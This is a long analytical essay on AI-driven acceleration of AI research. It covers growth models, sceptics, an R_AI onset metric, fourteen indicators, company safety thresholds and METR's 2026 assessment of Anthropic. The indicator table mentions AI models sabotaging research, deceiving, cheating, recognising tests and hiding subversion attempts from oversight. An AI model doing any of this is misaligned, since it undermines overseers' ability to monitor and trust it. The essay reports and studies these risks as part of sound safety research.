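The doubling times show why. If A starts at 2, the first four doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. They keep getting shorter, but so gradually that the total time grows without limit. With dA/dt = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A doubles infinitely many times in a finite period and reaches infinity.

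Both equations treat improvement as continuous, but real feedback loops work in steps. If a cycle can never take less than three months, at most 40 cycles fit into ten years. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity in that time, however large the gains. An asymptote is possible only if cycles shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Cycle lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not. With cycles that shrink fast enough, A reaches infinity even if every cycle adds the same amount.

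Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a floor. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly. Once generation times reach that floor, a constant percentage gain per cycle produces exponential growth at a steady rate. For example, a 50% gain every three months would multiply A about fivefold each year.

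This rules out the most extreme mathematical result but leaves most of the danger, because a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress every year.

### The general sceptics

AI researcher François Chollet disputes the view of intelligence behind the argument. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence is always skill at particular kinds of problems, and that people owe most of theirs to their bodies, their upbringing and a civilisation full of tools and books. A better brain in the same surroundings, he argues, would soon reach the limits of those surroundings. He also points out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress looks roughly linear despite a huge increase in the number of scientists. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives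 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, count Chollet among the critics who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent a sudden leap beyond human control.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) mainly argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence. It requires the growth of machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines far surpass humans, and Thorstad finds that the evidence points against this. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck could end the acceleration, and hardware has physical limits. In tasks such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

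The appeal to linear progress is the weakest part of both arguments, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chollet's point about surroundings applies more to a lone machine than to a company's models, which have tools, libraries and many copies. Science also never had a workforce that grew automatically with each discovery. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because the estimates of r still allow for both acceleration and decline.

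In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (November 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil accepted that AI could speed up AI research but doubted that a fixed stock of chips and data could support many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil put the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

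Erdil's doubts are part of a broader view of how economies change. In a 2025 interview reproduced in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu described the Industrial Revolution as a set of complementary changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, as well as in horsepower. In their view, highly intelligent AI would likewise be only one of many changes needed to transform an economy. This is a good reason to expect slow automation of the whole economy, but AI research depends on far fewer industries and could speed up much earlier.

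### Patel's change of mind and the researchers' views

Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn made it less useful at work. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) then predicted, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

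In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems in mathematics, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI is still much better at answering questions than at asking profound new ones. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, since mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want anything that makes training cheaper or models smarter. AI could find many such improvements by persistently testing and recombining known ideas.

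The results in mathematics are strong evidence against the claim that AI can't produce new ideas. They are weaker evidence about whether compute could limit the loop. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, but testing a training method takes experiments, and the final test may be a frontier run. Patel's comparison is therefore most convincing if small experiments reliably predict how large models will perform, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

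Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this progress in mathematics. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

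In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen recent progress firsthand, but their employers also profit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and makes it professionally risky to talk about an intelligence explosion. The sample also wasn't random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are therefore more useful for learning which arguments researchers make than for estimating how many experts hold each view.

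### What the limits imply for speed

If experiments must grow with frontier runs, or if the human share of the work shrinks slowly, the loop will be long and slow, and will depend on the supply of chips and people. It would still be slow only compared with an explosion, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year.

A short burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", is likely if AI is good at only some parts of model development. Suppose two necessary parts of training cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total efficiency doesn't quite double, because the other part still costs as much as before. Some methods also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Even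 a short burst could have large effects, though, since six months at ten times the present pace would bring five years of progress.

Sustained acceleration requires r to stay above 1 and researchers to keep finding ways around the limits on compute, human work and coordination. Even then, Ord expects the acceleration to end. In his account, the growth rate rises as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, the growth rate levels off, leaving fast exponential growth. The rate later falls as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

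A burst of software progress could also help pay for more chips, but that loop is slower because it requires building factories and data centres, which takes years.

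## What would count as evidence that it has begun

Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration implies an exact test for onset. If progress speeds up as AI improves while staff, chips and all other outside inputs stay constant, the loop has passed onset. Frontier companies are hiring people, buying chips and changing their methods all at once, so observers have to infer whether progress would speed up without those changes.

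Onset does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven explosion, but the acceleration could be slow or short-lived. They leave a precise, measurable definition of an explosion to future work.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Above 1, the outbreak grows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

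R_AI = χ · a / σ

- **a** is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches a successor system.
- **σ** (sigma) is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. It is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, which economists also call σ.

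Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of the gain gets through because people can't review the AI's work fast enough. Research then becomes 6% more productive. If further progress also becomes 8% harder, R_AI is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect fades with each generation. If the laboratory speeds up its reviews so that 90% of the gain gets through, R_AI rises to 9/8, or about 1.13, and the laboratory has passed onset without building a more capable model.

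R_AI is closely related to r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, the whole gain gets through, and capability is the logarithm of software quality, then a equals λ and σ equals β in the growth equation, so R_AI equals λ/β, which is r. Burtsev's version also covers laboratories where people still do some of the work.

Recursive self-improvement could also begin without any single company's reproduction number exceeding 1 from its own work. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

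### Why the beginning looks ordinary

In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up everything, including the depletion of easy ideas, so progress is faster but R_AI stays the same. A rich laboratory can therefore advance very quickly below the threshold, and a poorer one can pass it and still advance slowly, so rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of onset.

If a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, that lead shrinks over time below onset and grows above it. In Burtsev's model, the lead can't grow by more than a factor of R_AI per generation time, however many chips the laboratory has. If R_AI is 1.1 and each generation takes six months, the lead takes at least 3.6 years to double, which is too slow for anyone to distinguish reliably from the normal ups and downs of AI progress.

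Burtsev's simulations illustrate how misleading the pace of progress can be. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 24 years to reach general intelligence. In one scenario R_AI never reaches 1, the threshold for onset, yet feedback still saves almost three years. In another, R_AI rises modestly above 1 and falls back well before the AI reaches general intelligence, which takes about 13 years. Nobody has directly measured the main parameters, and Burtsev chose their values to show different kinds of behaviour, so these timings aren't forecasts.

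The claim that compute doesn't affect R_AI is also a simplification. More chips could let a laboratory test a larger share of its AI's ideas, which would raise χ. Burtsev acknowledges this possibility but leaves it out of the basic model.

### Two laboratories with equal progress

Suppose two laboratories each make their training methods three times as efficient one year and four times as efficient the next. Laboratory A triples its compute and research staff every year, while Laboratory B keeps both flat.

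A's record is weak evidence of onset. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, so tripling the inputs each year would by itself make training about three times as efficient. The improvement from three times to four could be a real effect of AI, but it is smaller than the differences between published estimates of algorithmic progress. A might still have passed onset, with its growing budget hiding the effect.

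B is more interesting, because its progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Something made up for that, and AI is the obvious candidate. But B's staff may have just started using coding agents that year, which would produce a single jump followed by a gradual return to the old pace. If B's progress keeps speeding up over the next few years while its inputs stay flat, the loop is sustaining itself.

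Research inputs are flat only if the number of chips running AI research agents is flat too. If B moved half of its chips from serving customers to running these agents, its research inputs grew a great deal even though it bought no new chips.

### Other explanations for a speed-up

Real companies look much more like A than B, so an investigator has to rule out ordinary causes one at a time.

| Possible cause | Observation that would separate it from self-improvement |
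|---|---|
| More compute | The speed-up disappears when researchers compare old and new methods using the same amount of compute |
| More staff | Progress per researcher stays the same, and teams that didn't grow show no speed-up |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise on familiar tests but not on new, private ones or in real research |
| A new training method | Progress jumps once and then returns to its old pace, instead of each advance helping to bring the next one sooner |
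| Ideas from competitors | The speed-up follows other companies' publications or new hires, and the company's own AI contributed little |

Compute is the hardest of these to rule out, because some methods work better at larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design in a small training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run with thirty times the compute. A company that only bought more chips would therefore seem to have improved its software. Testing each new method at several scales would expose this.

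A new training method that AI helped to find is also ambiguous evidence. One such discovery shows that AI contributes to research, but not that an AI trained with that method will find the next one any faster.

### How much should a speed-up change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these observations. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that recursive self-improvement has begun at a laboratory. The laboratory's models then improve twice as fast as they did the year before. If this would happen in 60% of cases where self-improvement had begun, and in 30% of cases where it hadn't, since growing budgets often have the same effect, then the observation is twice as likely after onset. The odds therefore rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

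Suppose auditors then find that progress per unit of staff and compute has risen over two successive model generations. Assume that, among laboratories whose pace has already doubled, such a rise occurs in 50% of cases where recursive self-improvement has begun and 5% of cases where it has not. The finding raises the odds of onset tenfold, to 20 to 9, which takes the probability from 18% to about 69%. If the auditors find no such rise, the probability falls from 18% to about 10%, its original level.

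The auditors' finding is much stronger evidence than the doubled pace, because fewer ordinary causes could produce it, although the doubled pace attracts more attention. A negative finding is weak reassurance, since a loop that had only just begun could easily produce one.

### Fourteen indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They group the measures by how the data would be collected.

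| Source | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks | Most tests cover tidy software problems, and answers can leak into training data |
| | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | An AI following instructions may behave differently from one acting on its own |
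| | Tests for deception, cheating and sabotage | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Better data or larger training runs can also reduce it |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Novelty can inflate them, and rising expectations can lower them |
| | AI's part in major decisions | Staff may play it down to protect their reputations |
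| Operations | How researchers spend their time | A change in company priorities has the same effect |
| | Defects in AI-made work | Existing checks may catch human mistakes more easily |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | An AI may hide them, and some may be misunderstandings |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Funding and hiring conditions also change both |
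| | How the company divides its compute | Customer demand and efficiency gains change it too |
| | Compute's share of research spending | Larger training runs and higher chip prices also raise it |
| | What AI may do without human approval | Approval may be a formality, or exceptions common |

Test scores and team trials are leading indicators, because a model can show that it can do research before a company relies on it. Most other indicators lag. Time records, headcounts and budgets change only after automation has happened, when there may be less opportunity to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) includes test scores among the metrics it calls lagging proxies. That is too harsh, because test scores can give some warning of what a company will soon automate, though only once the model exists.

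Headcount is especially easy to misread. Fewer researchers could mean that AI has replaced them, but the number may also grow until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while only they can do the remaining tasks. Those tasks also create a more serious problem for all these measures. Suppose AI does 95% of a laboratory's work, but progress still depends on people choosing which projects to pursue. The indicators would show heavy automation and little acceleration. If AI then learned to choose projects, progress might speed up sharply while the indicators moved by only a few points.

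Some indicators are more informative in combination. A growing company uses more compute for everything, so a rise in internal AI use is a better sign of automation if it outpaces the compute used to serve customers. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations check the results or run the surveys.

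### The figures that companies could publish

None of the fourteen indicators gives R_AI directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the figures needed to estimate whether the loop sustains itself. One of the biggest gaps is what companies spend on running AI researchers. Each input to research effort (staff, experimental compute and AI researchers) should be weighted by its share of spending, and nobody can set those weights without that figure.

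The missing figure could change how large a productivity gain is needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose running AI takes 20% of research spending and grows tenfold a year, while everything else triples. Research effort then grows about 3.8-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still triples, the return to research is about 0.82 instead of 1, and the productivity gain needed rises from about 15% to 19% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

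The same spending share gives another estimate of how close a company is to onset. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of one extra index point on research effort is roughly the share spent on running AI multiplied by γ (gamma). Gamma measures how much a better model adds compared with running more copies of the existing one. Past estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget would leave it just short.

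This would make the spending share unusually informative, but the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. A company could measure γ again with current models.

Cunningham and colleagues also want to know:

- how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024
- how many of their staff are researchers and how many are engineers
- how efficient new algorithms are at different scales
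- what share of technical advances AI produced.

They also suggest a cheap survey. Managers would estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop the loop. The answers would be guesses, and managers who have never had twice the compute may guess badly.

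### Withholding AI at random

The most convincing way to measure AI's effect on research is a randomized experiment. A company could randomly assign comparable projects to use its newest model, an older model or no AI, and give each project equal staff and compute. After several months, reviewers who didn't know which group a project was in would count the improvements that worked in a larger training run.

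Random assignment rules out many alternative explanations. If the groups are large enough, their researchers should be equally able and their problems equally hard on average, so a difference in results must come from access to AI. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of the benefits of extra capability. The most important comparison is between a newer model and an older one, because onset depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds. Comparing researchers who have AI with researchers who have none measures total uplift.

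Such a trial would be expensive, and a company might refuse to slow down important projects while its competitors advance. Even a well-run trial could give misleading results. People who haven't written code by hand for a year may work badly without AI, which would exaggerate its value. Ideas from the groups with AI may also spread to the groups without it and make its effect look smaller. A trial lasting a few months can't show whether AI chooses good long-term research directions.

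A trial would measure a and possibly χ, but not how quickly research gets harder. The company would have to repeat the trial with each new model and compare the results with long-term data on progress per unit of input. If each model added more than the last, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, that would be about the strongest possible evidence of onset.

### What the company thresholds require

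Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all include thresholds for AI research ability.

| Policy | Threshold | How the company judges it | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Its own assessment of its models and of the pace of progress | Central logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, ambitious security projects and published Risk Reports with outside review |
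| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025: High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Capability tests and expert judgement | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025: Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | As for High, plus the observed pace of progress | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
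| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Research ability that could, if poorly managed, weaken society's ability to manage AI risks | Early-warning tests, expert judgement and its own data on how much AI speeds up its research | Adequate security, plus a safety case (a structured argument that risk is acceptable) before external or high-risk internal use |

Anthropic's second condition comes closest to a test for onset. The company compares the pace of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without major help from AI. It excludes speed-ups caused by hiring, compute or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

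"Double the rate" is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less.

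Google DeepMind's September 2025 version was more specific about the threshold. It set one level for models whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give itself time to respond. It treats its own research as good evidence because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

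None of these thresholds is the same as onset. Full automation doesn't guarantee onset, which could also come while the pace was still far from double. OpenAI's High level is based on how useful AI is to researchers, which is weak evidence of whether that help compounds.

The duties differ even more than the definitions. Of the three, only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, points out that the company hadn't yet specified its safeguards for that level. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards before external or high-risk internal use, but not before further development. It may also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. Anthropic's table calls for outside review of Risk Reports at this threshold, but its detailed rules require a full review only if the public version omits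 information outsiders would need to judge the risk.

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. They could reduce the risk of deciding too late by acting when they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI did this for cyber capabilities in 2026, when it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measurements of research automation but haven't proposed thresholds that would trigger limits. Such thresholds are hard to choose. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a cap on the share of compute used to run AI researchers would be fairly easy to check, but a company could stay below it and still begin recursive self-improvement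 by making each AI researcher more capable.

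## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data that could reveal the onset of self-sustaining acceleration, and in 2026 they began to publish some of it. Anthropic released figures about its own research in June, and OpenAI followed in September and November. METR examined Anthropic's unpublished data between August and October and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI.

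### Code and self-reports

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The May figure is conservative because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude writes, and some of the other lines came from automatic tools instead of people. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

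The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July analysis for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that eight times the code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. Kwa estimated a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times, even assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The argument fails if Claude uses more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, or if much of the new code has little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and Anthropic has internal data that could settle part of the dispute.

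In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so that estimate overstates the time the company saved.

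In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asked Anthropic for the exact question, how long people had spent answering it, and the company's own estimate of the gain.

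People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced open-source developers were about 20% slower when they used AI tools. In a survey the following May, METR (2026) reported that people in the experiment had overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved a lot since the experiment, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still overestimate how much AI helps them.

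*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems METR had when it tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. METR also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. So the experiments don't provide a trustworthy figure to compare with the survey.

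Even if each researcher really were four times as productive, the company as a whole would not work four times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude now writes so much code. In its system card for Mythos Preview (a document describing the model's tests), the company put its overall gain in research and development at "well short of" twofold.

### Execution and judgement

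Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this doesn't mean that real training runs could go 52 times faster. But the exercise stayed the same, so the difference between the two models is real.

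Anthropic also let agents run a whole research project, published in April 2026, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and reached 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

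People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. If such failures are common, a company will need many expensive experiments no matter how good its agents are, as Whitfill and Wu warned.

Deciding what to try next is closer to the skill that people still supply. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

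The selection favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would win about 42% of the time overall, but the real mix could be quite different.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. With a sample this small, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. A Claude judge might also favor suggestions that resemble its own. The low score on strong human moves is somewhat reassuring, because it means the judge doesn't automatically favor the model's suggestions.

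### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI found that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, whereas research productivity depends on what the agents find. An agent can easily spend eight hours on a dead end. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably grow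 more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judged results and decided which systems to scale up.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows more clearly what the intern can do. As Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). So a system that can do some jobs lasting days still can't finish more than half of those lasting a few hours on its own. Someone has to find the failures, which takes up some of the time the successes save.

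Udinmwen also reported that some researchers ran up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, or more than $5 million over 250 working days. The share of research spending that goes to running AI is among the figures Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. These bills suggest that share could be large, but the heaviest users may be very different from everyone else.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

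METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

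The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the most detailed account of the results.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
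| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Including their models could then distort the comparison, and 1.9 might still be about right.

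The estimated speedup also depends heavily on the starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview, compared two dates. If the faster trend begins with Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it begins with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The second result rests on only about two months of progress, so it is better evidence about the method's sensitivity than about Anthropic's rate of progress.

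Unlike outside analysts, METR could include unreleased models in its analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the trend. That interpretation no longer fits when the internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, to about 1.9.

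All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR saw this as one way its findings could overstate the acceleration, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Messier work, such as choosing a research direction, may have sped up much less.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

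METR's best guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, AI contributed 0.72 and other causes contributed 0.18. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

The 80% figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR is more confident that growth in training compute, one of the most obvious alternative explanations, does not account for the acceleration. Other explanations remain, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

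A new training method can speed up AI progress by itself. Epoch AI found that progress since 2023 had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released reasoning models well before October 2025, so the switch to them can't easily explain a speed-up after that date. Further advances in training them could explain it, whether or not AI helped to find those advances.

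Outsiders can't assess METR's reasons for ruling this out as the main cause, because Anthropic removed them. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

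The redacted material therefore doesn't contain a proof. Still, METR saw more evidence than it published, and Chan and Huamani report that its team believed the pace had doubled, despite some disagreement among its members. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the finding surprised METR's staff, it is less likely to be wishful thinking.

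### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress is an early warning if AI plausibly caused a large part of it, and the company then takes on extra duties. METR and Anthropic disagree about how clearly the company described its position in its August 2026 risk report.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have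 been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right that a reader of the public version would conclude that Anthropic had measured the speed-up and found it below the threshold, when the company couldn't tell whether it was above or below. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the early-warning threshold with them.

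Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, offered too few answers and asked its questions in an unhelpful way. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's most important objection was that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which METR later reported finding.

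In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

There are decent arguments against Cotra's reading. The main estimate is 1.9 rather than 2, and subtracting the fifth of the speed-up that METR attributes to other causes leaves about 1.7. The policy uses the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, which may have been faster than the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy also refers to overall progress, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

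The baseline could also make the speed-up over an unassisted Anthropic look too small. Claude was already writing a good deal of code during 2025, so the "earlier pace" probably includes some help from AI.

All these corrections are small compared with the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From the published figures, Anthropic can neither confirm nor rule out that it has crossed the threshold. Since the threshold is meant to give an early warning, this uncertainty is a good reason to take on the extra duties without waiting for a more precise number.

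### The companies' interests

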